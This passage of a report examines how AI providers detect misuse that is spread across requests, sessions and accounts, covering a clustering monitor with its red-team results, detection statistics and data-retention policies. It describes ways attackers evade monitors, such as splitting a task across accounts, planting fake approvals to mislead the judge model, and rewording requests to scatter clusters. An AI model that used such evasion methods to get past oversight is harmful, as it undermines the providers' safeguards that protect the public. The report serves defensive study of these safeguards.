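5. If the request or its cluster is suspicious enough, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier entries and decides whether to allow it. All other requests go through.

The matching in step 3 follows this formula:

j\* = arg max ⟨e, c(j)⟩, for j = 1 to M

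Here e is the vector of the new request, c(j) is the centre of cluster j, and M is the number of clusters. The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. "Arg max" means the system picks the cluster with the highest dot product.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the new request has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and there are three clusters.

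| Cluster centre | Dot product with (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|
| A: (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 |
| B: (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| C: (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.00 |

The request is closest to B. If the minimum similarity is 0.9, the request joins B, and B's centre moves slightly towards it. If the minimum is 0.97, the request starts a new cluster.

Comparing each new request only with the cluster centres saves a great deal of computing. Regrouping all the traffic whenever a request arrives would mean comparing every transcript with every other, and that work grows with the square of the number of transcripts. Comparing the new request with each earlier transcript takes less work, but the work still grows with every transcript stored. With 100,000 transcripts in 2,000 clusters, regrouping takes about 5 billion comparisons, checking every earlier transcript takes 100,000, and checking the centres takes 2,000, plus a little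 sorting. The saving lasts only while there are far fewer clusters than transcripts, and more varied traffic needs more clusters.

A cluster can trigger step 5 even if none of its requests would do so alone. Its highest scores must add up to more than a set total, and enough of them must exceed a minimum. For example, if the system looks at the top four scores and requires at least 0.3 for each and 1.5 in total, then scores of 0.45, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.35 would trigger the language model because they add up to 1.6. The model is instructed to look for a coherent attack across sessions and to treat repetition in different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition in one. It is also told not to refuse a request merely because somebody mentions a vulnerability.

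As in Anthropic's Clio, though, the clusters group entries by subject rather than by person. The language model has to determine whether the entries belong to one operation or are merely similar, and it has no account data beyond a label for each session.

### How many campaigns it caught, and how soon

Brown and colleagues had their automated coordinator spread cybersecurity exercises, in which the player has to break into a prepared system, over several accounts. These attacks could take more than twice as many actions as earlier kinds of attack before a standard monitor detected them.

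The researchers hid 50 such campaigns among harmless conversations from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different harmless traffic. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, as their judge.

| Harmless traffic per unit of harmful traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
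| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter about false alarms | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, at the same false positive rate | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, more lenient | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, at the same recall | 85.0% | 9.01% |

The stateful monitor did better in every comparison. At the same false positive rate of 1.47%, it caught five or six more of the 50 campaigns, a lead of about eleven percentage points. The five repetitions changed the harmless traffic but not the attacks, so they give little evidence of how well the monitor would detect other attacks. The last two rows are more impressive because the stateful monitor caught as many campaigns while disturbing fewer than half as many honest users. According to Brown and colleagues, the advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows very large.

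Time to detection is the number of harmful turns an attacker gets through before the monitor refuses one. A campaign the monitor misses altogether is scored at its full length. With a hundred times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor took 25.4 turns, almost a third fewer than the standard monitor's 37.2. These figures appear to be 99th percentiles, so a typical campaign would be detected sooner.

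The difference in time reflects how many campaigns each monitor caught as well as how quickly it caught them. At these settings the stateful monitor caught 85% of the campaigns and the standard monitor 68.3%, and every missed campaign counts at full length. Still, either monitor can intervene during an attack.

Compared with the standard monitor, the extra checks added little delay to about 99% of requests, because these needed only a score and a quick search for the nearest cluster. The other 1% or so had to wait for the language model to read the collected evidence. Honest security professionals would probably have to wait more often than other users.

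### The red-team exercise

A fixed set of attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so Brown and colleagues also had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. These red-teamers made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user identities. They had much more information than a real attacker would, including every request's suspicion score and cluster.

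The monitor had two faults. Superficial changes in wording could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no single cluster contained enough evidence. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The researchers then had the monitor consult a group of related clusters instead of just the nearest one, remove duplicates, and pass on only the most suspicious entries.

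The red-teamers used four kinds of attack. In 644 sessions, they planted fake approvals in their requests to mislead the language model that reads the evidence, and the monitor caught 528 of these sessions (82%). It caught all 29 sessions in which they split a task within one conversation. They also distributed tasks over several accounts, which the monitor was built to detect, and used ordinary jailbreaks that passed off an attack as routine code review or debugging. For these last two kinds, the monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions.

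The researchers had not expected the monitor to help against jailbreaks, which usually fit into a single conversation. But people who write jailbreaks seldom succeed at the first attempt, so they try one variant after another, often from a new account. The variants are similar enough to end up in the same cluster, whereas a standard monitor assesses each one separately. This may be the method's most practical use, because such attacks require only one persistent person rather than an elaborate conspiracy.

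Brown and colleagues accept that, after the exercise, an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the parts of a task, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

### From simulated traffic to a real service

The monitor's false positive rates are too high for it to be used, as it stands, to refuse requests from the general public. At 1.47%, someone who has five harmless conversations a day would be wrongly refused about once every two weeks. Anthropic's most recent published classifier refused 0.05% of real traffic, roughly a thirtieth of that rate, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one counts conversations and the other counts requests. A provider could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead, but 1.47% of a large service's traffic would be far too much for people to read.

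The mix of traffic in the experiments also made the monitor's task easier than it would be in practice. Even the larger test had only a hundred times as much harmless traffic as harmful, and real campaigns are far rarer than that. The harmless conversations were mostly ordinary coding and web tasks, but a real service also has customers who learn their trade by solving the same security exercises that the experiment counted as misuse. Brown and colleagues don't suggest that providers should ban these exercises, and they note that their rules can block legitimate defensive work.

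It is also unclear whether clustering would work outside cybersecurity. The parts of a hacking exercise concern one target and often mention the same files, which helps the embedding group them. A biological project might involve questions about equipment, growth conditions and shipping that share little vocabulary, and the embedding would place each one near similar questions from students and researchers. The 2025 benchmark supports this worry. When Brown and colleagues mapped a language model's internal activations for the biology questions, the decomposed parts mostly fell among the harmless questions, while jailbreak prompts fell near the refused ones. None of these studies tested clustering on a biological campaign. Magnet's expert lists might suit biology better, since they don't require the parts to resemble each other, but someone would have to write down the components of a weapon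 to look for them.

A provider could probably improve on these results by using a larger model. GPT-4.1 mini was small even when the researchers used it, and in the 2025 benchmark the larger model improved far more when given a user's history. The clustering monitor also didn't use payment details or network addresses, which have helped Anthropic's investigators link accounts. Combining such links with the content of requests might reveal campaigns that neither would reveal alone.

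That only helps if the accounts have some detectable connection. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten policies against attackers whose accounts nobody could link. The policies included *TwinGate* and an adaptation of the clustering monitor. In their tests, each policy either failed to stop the attacks or refused too many harmless requests.

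## How do rarity, time and scattered accounts limit detection?

Harmful campaigns are so rare that even an accurate detector mostly flags honest users. A provider can wait for more evidence before it acts, but a campaign that moves slowly, or through many accounts, leaves little evidence in any one period or account.

### Why most flags are wrong

A hypothetical service handles 10 million conversations a day, 10 of them harmful. Its detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. On an average day it finds 8 harmful conversations and wrongly flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 12,500 is correct.

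Before the detector runs, the odds that a given conversation is harmful are one to a million. The detector flags 80% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies those odds by 80, and only about one flag in 12,500 is right. Perfect recall would barely help, raising that to about one in 10,000. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would help far more, raising it to about one in 125.

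A provider can get a similar improvement from a second, stricter stage that examines only the flagged conversations. In the table, this stage keeps 90% of the harmful conversations it receives. The last column is based on an assumed ten minutes of review per flag and an eight-hour workday for each reviewer.

| Detector | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
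|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8 | 100,000 | 1 in 12,500 | About 2,080 |
| With a second stage that wrongly keeps 1% | 7.2 | 1,000 | 1 in 140 | 21 |
| With a second stage that wrongly keeps 10% | 7.2 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,400 | About 210 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the middle one. Many of the harmless conversations that the first stage wrongly flags come from people such as virologists and security testers, whose work the second stage is likely to flag too. Extra stages help most when they make different mistakes, as Anthropic's probe and classifier apparently do.

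Even in the middle row, 21 people would read flags all day, and each would see a harmful conversation about once every three days. Reviewers who see almost only honest work may well miss the rare harmful conversation. A third stage as good as the second would leave about three hours of reading for one person, but only if its errors were independent of those of the first two.

A recall of 80% is also a high estimate for gradual misuse. When Brown and colleagues spread attacks over several accounts, a standard monitor caught them only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack.

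### Adding up weak evidence

If one conversation can't settle the matter, a provider can keep a running total of evidence for each user. Statisticians measure such evidence with the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how often a campaign and an honest user would produce the same request:

evidence = ln [ p(request, if from a campaign) / p(request, if from an honest user) ]

For example, if one kind of request makes up 1.1% of campaign traffic and 1% of honest traffic, each such request adds ln 1.1, or about 0.1, to the total. A request more typical of honest users lowers the total.

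In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald built a test on such totals. The tester sets an upper and a lower limit in advance, then adds up the evidence as it arrives. The tester accepts one explanation if the total reaches the upper limit and the other if it reaches the lower limit, and keeps collecting evidence until then. The test therefore ends sooner when the evidence is clearer.

Suppose a provider sets the upper limit at 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. The alarm then goes off only when a user's requests are a million times as likely if the user is running a campaign as they are if the user is honest. If the probabilities behind the scores are right, at most one honest user in a million will ever reach that limit. But if only one user in a million is running a campaign, an account that just reaches the limit is as likely to be harmless as harmful.

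If each request in a campaign adds 0.1 units on average, the alarm would go off after about 138 requests, though some campaigns would set it off much sooner and others much later. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of campaigns would have a total between 8.5 and 19 units after 138 requests.

The same campaign looks quite different when the provider can combine only part of it. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

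| What the provider can combine | Total evidence | Odds of misuse, starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All 138 requests, from one account | 13.8 | About even |
| A 30-day window, with one request a day | 3 | 1 in 50,000 |
| One of 20 unlinked accounts, with about 7 requests | 0.7 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 of those 20 accounts, correctly linked | 6.9 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A 30-day window, with requests worth 0.5 each | 15 | About 3 to 1 in favour of misuse |

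With 20 unlinked accounts, each account's requests only double the odds of misuse, and no investigator would open a case for that. Detection is harder still when the requests are also spread over time. A misuser who sends one request a day in total across 20 accounts leaves only one or two requests per account in a 30-day window, or about 0.15 units of evidence.

A longer memory helps detect the slow campaign in the second row, which would require about 138 days of history. Anthropic correlates activity over a rolling window but does not disclose its length, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic keeps records of its most capable models for 30 days but has not claimed that this is the period detection requires. In principle, a provider could keep only the running total and delete the text, but investigators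 would then be unable to check how an account had reached its score.

Stronger signals make the campaign easier to detect without any extra memory. At 0.5 units per request, 28 requests are enough to set off the alarm, so the provider detects the campaign within the month. To get signals this strong, the provider would need a better detector or more revealing data, such as the answers and tool calls as well as the requests.

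Wald's lower limit is harder to use here. A factory inspector can stop testing a batch of goods after accepting it, but a provider can't clear a user permanently, because an honest customer may later turn to misuse or have their account stolen. If the provider instead keeps adding evidence to the total, years of honest use push it so far below zero that a later campaign may never trigger the alarm. One remedy is to stop the total from falling below zero. However, each return to zero then starts a new test that could end in a false alarm, so the limit of one false alarm per million users no longer holds over an account's whole life.

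### When the sum is wrong

Adding up the scores is correct only if each request contributes new evidence, meaning that the requests are independent given whether the user is honest. Real requests rarely are, because people make many requests while working on the same project.

Suppose a virologist asks 138 questions about one virus, and each scores 0.1 because questions about that virus are slightly more common in campaigns. Her total reaches 13.8 and sets off the alarm, although all 138 questions reflect a single fact, the subject of her work, which would add only about 0.1 if counted once. A user who resends a question after a connection error also scores twice for it.

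Dependence can also hide evidence. In the village raffle, four answers that leaked almost nothing one by one left only four possible tickets when taken together. Two requests may likewise be ordinary separately and alarming as a pair, and a simple sum misses this. The correct calculation judges each request in the light of all the earlier ones:

evidence = ln [ p(request, given the history, if from a campaign) / p(request, given the history, if from an honest user) ]

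Judging each question in light of earlier ones also handles repetition, because a repeated question is unsurprising from either a legitimate or a malicious user and so adds almost no evidence. However, this requires a system that reads the history and someone who knows how misuse campaigns usually unfold.

Providers have few confirmed campaigns to learn this from. Distinguishing a rate of 1.1% from one of 1% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 40,000 requests known to come from campaigns. Those requests would all come from people who were caught, and more careful misusers may behave differently. If their requests add only 0.05 units on average, the alarm needs 276 of them. If the average is zero, waiting for more requests will not help.

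### Linking accounts, rightly and wrongly

The 20 accounts in the illustration yield the full 13.8 units once the provider knows they belong together. But wrongly linking accounts can make honest people look suspicious, especially if the monitor keeps only the worst requests.

Suppose 100 people in an office share one network address, and each has a 2% chance of sending one suspicious-looking request in a given month. A monitor that raises an alarm at four such requests would almost never flag anyone if it tracked each person separately, but it would raise a false alarm about one month in seven if it treated the office as one user. A monitor that also subtracts evidence for honest requests could miss a real misuser, because the ordinary work of 99 colleagues could offset that person's suspicious requests.

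Shared equipment is weak evidence of a link between accounts because misusers often rent it from the same suppliers. Anthropic found that some of the false accounts it had traced to Alibaba were also passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all the traffic to Alibaba would have treated three companies' requests as one company's.

The people behind an account may not know that they are using the model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. One customer, an engineer building an internal system at a large state-owned company, had no way of knowing that the requests went to Anthropic. Moonshot was misusing Claude, but an investigator could not infer its aims from the engineer's request or treat its conduct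 as evidence against the engineer.

Campaigns to copy a model are a useful precedent because each exchange in them can also look ordinary. Anthropic blocks and bans only when it is confident that a whole set of requests belongs to such a campaign.

The company now also has Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes collected answers less useful for training another model even if the company never recognises the campaign. Most customers can do without the reasoning that a copier wants. This defence is harder to apply against someone seeking dangerous knowledge, because that person wants the answer itself, and a vaguer answer would also be worse for everyone else.

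### Making new accounts costly

Misusers can spread a campaign across many accounts only if accounts are easy to get, and there are signs that they are. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. The company banned 1.45 million in the previous six months.

These bans cover every kind of breach, including use from countries where Anthropic offers no service, so the increase doesn't mean that dangerous misuse grew eightfold. Better detection of account resellers could produce the same increase. Users appealed 398,000 of the bans, and Anthropic overturned 42,000, more than one in ten of those appealed. The overturned bans were 0.4% of the total, but people who never appealed may also have been banned by mistake.

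Identity checks are meant to make replacement accounts harder to obtain. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic began asking some users to verify their identity in April 2026. According to the company's September report, signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, can lead to a check, and accounts that fail it lose access. Most users can therefore avoid a check, but so can a misuser whose accounts show none of these signs.

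If such checks forced the misuser in the illustration to use two accounts instead of 20, each would collect 6.9 units. The odds of misuse for each account would rise from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 1,000. A provider could hardly ban someone on that evidence, but it could reasonably have a stronger model read the account's whole history.

The published ban figures do not show how many misusers the checks have turned away, and individual cases suggest that determined people evade the checks. The operator of the platform for life scientists described earlier returned through ordinary subscriptions registered to new identities. Other networks use false identities and stolen cards.

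Stolen access keys, like those the French-speaking activist used, bypass identity checks, so the provider has to notice a change in the account's behaviour over time. Existing accounts also become more valuable to steal or rent as new ones become more expensive.

Vetted access goes further, and Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that this is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It also makes misuse easier to detect. Suppose one of 5,000 approved biologists is a misuser. The odds start at one in 5,000 instead of one in a million, so 8.5 units bring them to even, and the misuser reaches that total after about 85 requests instead of 138. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of the members, investigators have 50 people to check, few enough to phone. To spread requests over 19 more accounts, the misuser would have to invent 19 more scientists with credible employers.

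That calculation does not prove that real programmes work so well. A small programme also excludes many honest researchers, and those not backed by a well-known institution would probably find it hardest to get in.

### What no provider can see alone

A provider may be able to link the accounts within its own service. But if the misuser divides the 138 requests equally among three companies, each company holds 4.6 units, which corresponds to odds of about 1 in 10,000. The combined total is enough for an alarm, but none of the companies can calculate it.

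One of the copying campaigns was divided between companies in this way. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu wanted to copy the computer security skills of leading American models. It first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. It then sent its security questions to another American company's top model and used Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers.

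The most revealing requests may also be the first that users send to other companies' models. The platform for life scientists sent sensitive biology questions to rival models, and its developer had a test that failed if such questions reached Claude. Claude continued to edit documents about the chikungunya research, which stressed how the changes weakened the virus. The work left on Anthropic's service was therefore less suspicious than the project as a whole. Stricter safeguards at one company can have this effect even when they work as intended.

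Companies exchange some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the six companies taking part as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

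- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways past a model's safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them. Members may share information about possible threat actors and technical traces of their activity.
- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also says the Forum has used the arrangement to develop guidance on requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

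In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet (Google's parent company) announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD.

This helps most after one company has recognised a campaign, because it can then pass on what it knows and the others can search their own logs. In the illustration, no company has recognised the campaign. Each has an account with 4.6 units of evidence, but also thousands of honest customers with similar scores. Neither of the Forum's documents describes members pooling customer records or weak suspicions of this kind. A user who asks only permitted questions from a genuine account also doesn't clearly fit the definition of a threat, since the access is authorised and the user doesn't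 manipulate the model.

Companies have good reason to be cautious, because exchanging lists of mildly suspicious customers would expose mostly innocent people to rival companies. The Forum must also comply with competition law, and it warns that companies will share less if they fear that sharing will lead to penalties or lawsuits.

Some sharing happens outside the Forum. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details to the developers of the other models involved and told Apple and Google the publisher names the apps used in their stores. It also published the operation's web domains and a network address, so companies without an agreement could look for the same operator too.

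### How far behind are open-weight models?

Information sharing cannot help detect misuse of an open-weight model that somebody runs privately, because there is no log to search and no account to ban. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can also remove the guardrails.

How much a misuser gives up by switching to such a model depends on how far it trails the best closed ones. Several groups estimate this by asking how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open one does now. They include AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the research organisation Epoch AI, which collects its findings in *Open-weight models*. The most recent estimate comes from the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

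| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Computer security | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Computer security | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall ability, best American open model | 177 days |

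The best open model in Raschka's comparison was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before the comparison. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Raschka relies on a single index and counts only public models, so companies may have reached the same level earlier in private.

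The lag seems to be longer in computer security than overall. AISI gives a range because the open model GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow exercises and seven months behind on longer attacks against simulated networks. AISI had previously measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in this field than the strongest closed American models. The table has no separate figures for biology.

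Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap could widen again, perhaps to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and find it harder to copy American models. If so, detecting copying campaigns also helps against gradual misuse, by keeping misusers dependent on the provider for longer. Anthropic's research found that a copied model can gain dangerous abilities even if the exchanges used to train it hardly touch on dangerous subjects, and that the original's safeguards do not carry over.

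A slow campaign can last longer than the few months by which open models lag behind frontier models. The misuser in the example, who sends one request a day, sets off the alarm after 138 days. By then, an open model may match the one the misuser started with, on Raschka's overall measure. A ban would cut off access to the newest model but might not end the project.

Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who did this on private equipment would leave no trace with any AI company, so defenders would have to notice the attack itself.

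Even so, many misusers have kept using hosted models. The bird flu researcher settled for two of Anthropic's weaker models, although comparable open models presumably existed. Hosted models are convenient, and the best are still more capable than open ones, so providers continue to get at least some of the evidence.

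## Who may keep and read the records?

A provider can connect requests made on different days only if someone stores them, and many customers would prefer that their requests not be stored. Law firms handle privileged material, banks handle information that could move markets, and hospitals handle patient records. Rules limit who may see such data, and a firm that gives it to another supplier may have to notify its own clients and rewrite its contracts.

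Stored conversations can also reach people who were never meant to have them. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data.

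### What zero data retention still allows

Zero data retention rules out storing conversations, but live classifiers can still check and block text as it passes through the model. Anthropic also keeps the classifiers' results. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep the text for up to two years if its automated systems flag a session. OpenAI makes an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which it keeps for manual review and reporting.

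Keeping the text of only flagged sessions leaves little evidence of a slow campaign. Suppose a misuser spreads ten requests over ten sessions and a classifier flags only the sixth. The provider may then have the text of the sixth session, but only classifier results for the other nine. It could add up those results, but no investigator could read the nine sessions to check whether they belonged to the same project.

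A provider can also keep only the flagged traffic. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, does this with most OpenAI models on Bedrock, its service for using models from several developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says AWS keeps flagged traffic from these models for up to 30 days, but keeps all traffic from Claude Fable 5. Keeping only flagged traffic exposes fewer honest users, but the provider loses any part of a campaign that looked harmless when it arrived.

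### The dispute over the 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires all prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days for "Mythos-class" models, meaning these two models, their successors and future models of similar ability. Nothing changed for consumers because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

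Anthropic said it stored conversations because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Its examples were espionage, data extortion and "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will work. By default, no employee could read the conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and the system recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic deleted the conversations after 30 days unless its systems had flagged them or the law required it to keep them.

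Businesses with zero data retention had to turn on data storage to use the new models, and many declined. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps secret, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because running them would have exposed the questions. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that AWS had introduced the change without warning and that a single setting applied it to a customer's whole account. It also doubted that Anthropic would withstand government pressure to hand over the data. After the June suspension, InfoQ (2026) advised teams that had enabled data sharing during the models' three days online to restore zero retention.

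In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the company also saw a real danger to its business, especially if competitors did not adopt the same rule.

OpenAI instead promised on 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), that eligible businesses could keep using its most advanced models without having their conversations stored. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across related interactions without showing their content to OpenAI's staff.

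Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. AWS says this exemption ends on 31 December 2026. Anthropic therefore accepted the blind spot that the rule was meant to remove, for selected customers and for several months. It may have considered these customers low-risk, or decided that it could not risk losing them.

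### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

The system entered public beta on 23 November. It works as follows, according to the company's announcement, *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*:

1. An employee of the customer sends a request. Safeguards screen it individually, as they do under zero data retention.
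2. The request and the answer go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. The customer holds the encryption keys and decides who may open the files. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
3. Automated software searches a rolling window of these conversations for patterns across sessions and accounts. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, for stolen credentials and for agents that exceed their users' intentions.
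4. If the software finds a possible threat, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert record that contains neither prompts nor answers. The customer can feed these records into the system where it collects its other security alerts.
5. The customer's own staff read the conversations concerned and decide what to do.

Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for these models, told Metz that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the conversations. He said the customer's alert includes details about the related transcripts. A Safety Case contains no text, so the customer's staff presumably use these details to find the transcripts in their own storage.

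On Bedrock and on Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the scans and the data stays in its environment. It is unclear how often the scans run. Metz mentions "occasional 15-minute scans", which could mean scans that last 15 minutes, but Anews' *Anthropic rolls out zero-data-retention option for advanced AI models* (2026), a summary of the same Bloomberg report, says the software scans every 15 minutes. At that rate, it would scan about twelve times during a three-hour break-in like the one Anthropic linked to ShinyHunters. If scans are only occasional, the break-in might be over before one runs.

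Under the new system, Anthropic keeps nothing after the transfer, and the customer has to keep the conversations instead. Press reports therefore seem to contradict each other on whether the 30-day rule still exists. CX Today's article is headlined *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, while Metz writes that customers must still retain prompts and answers for 30 days. A bank that deleted them after a day would presumably break the terms for using Fable. Customer-owned storage is optional, and businesses that don't choose it remain under the June arrangement unless they have an exemption.

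"Cannot open" applies to people, not software. The DeepLearning.AI article objects that software has to decrypt and read a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored, and Anthropic wrote the software. Customers therefore have to trust that only the alert leaves their storage. When the article appeared, before the beta, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published an independent audit of its design.

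OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert from its system and can use them to decide whether to act against a customer. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers. The table compares the arrangements in which someone stores the conversations.

| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud company | A few approved reviewers, for example after a flag; on Bedrock, AWS may review flagged traffic |
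| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI: zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer chooses to share |
| OpenAI: Private Retention | OpenAI, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI: Safety Retention | OpenAI, for content its classifiers flag | OpenAI's staff |

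OpenAI may impose Safety Retention on a customer when it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to notify the customer in writing beforehand. This is fair to an honest business, but it also gives a dishonest one the chance to stop or move elsewhere before retention begins.

### Which campaigns could the scans miss?

Anthropic says its system can connect sessions and accounts, presumably only within one customer, since each customer's records are stored separately under separate keys. Anthropic has not described comparing one customer's conversations with another's. It does receive alerts from all customers, so it could notice if five of them had similar alerts in the same week. But a campaign divided among five customers may leave too little evidence at any one of them to trigger an alert, just as one divided among rival providers would.

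The clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues tested could in principle connect such requests, because it ignores who sent them. But it would need a vector for every request in one place, and these vectors reflect what the texts are about, so customers who refuse to share their conversations might well refuse to share the vectors too.

This gap matters most when customers use Claude to build products for the public, because one person can sign up for several of these products under different names. It matters less for a bank, whose users are mostly its own employees, because the bank has identified them and can question them.

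If the customer is the one misusing the model, the alert warns it that its project has been flagged. Anthropic learns about the alert but cannot read the conversations, and the customer decides how to respond. Anthropic's announcement leaves open whether an alert alone can lead to a ban, what happens if a customer ignores it, and how Anthropic would notice if someone removed records before a scan.

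Anthropic's main protection against misuse under zero-retention arrangements is its choice of customers, since a front company would first have to qualify. Misusers value these arrangements. For example, the platform for life scientists that Anthropic shut down in May had used a zero-retention service to hide its users' requests.

The design works much better when credentials are stolen, because the customer is then a victim and wants to know. A thief's requests may look ordinary individually, but the customer can ask the employee whose key was used whether they sent them.

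Even an honest customer needs someone to read the alerts, as Help Net Security points out. Suppose a hospital group has 5,000 employees who each hold ten conversations a day. If the system raises one false alert per 10,000 conversations, the hospital group gets five a day, which take less than an hour to review at ten minutes each. At one per 1,000, it gets 50 a day, more than a full day's work for one person. Anthropic gave no false positive rate when it announced the system. A large bank already employs people for this kind of work, but a small clinic may not, so its alerts could go unread.

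Where such staff exist, they may judge better than the provider could, because they can check whether a penetration test had the owner's permission or whether a scientist's project has passed an ethics review. A model usually cannot verify either from the conversation.

Slow misuse campaigns could also outlast the rolling window, whose length Anthropic has not disclosed. Storing records for longer would help detect these campaigns, but would leave more records for thieves to steal or courts to obtain.

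### Hiding conversations while the model works

Metz reports that OpenAI has an early trial of private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its technology processes them. Ordinary encryption protects text while it is stored or sent over a network, but a model normally has to work on decrypted text, which whoever controls the computer could read.

OpenAI has not said publicly how its trial works, but Tetali, a member of its staff, discusses some of the likely techniques in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. One is confidential computing, in which the processor seals off part of its memory so that even the machine's operator cannot look inside. Another is remote attestation, in which the hardware issues a signed statement of which software is running in the sealed area, and the customer's computer checks it before sending anything. Tetali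 argues that such tools can improve both privacy and safety.

Under private inference, a classifier could still run inside the sealed area with the model, read the exchange and block the answer. A probe could work there too, since it uses numbers the model has already computed. The provider might learn only that the classifier had blocked something, and perhaps the category.

Keeping the classifier accurate would be harder because staff could not read the blocked exchanges to find false alarms, or collect new kinds of attack from real traffic. They would depend on testers, volunteers and machine-written examples. Customers would also want to know what the sealed software reports to the provider. The provider could publish the code for outsiders to inspect, but misusers could then study it for weaknesses.

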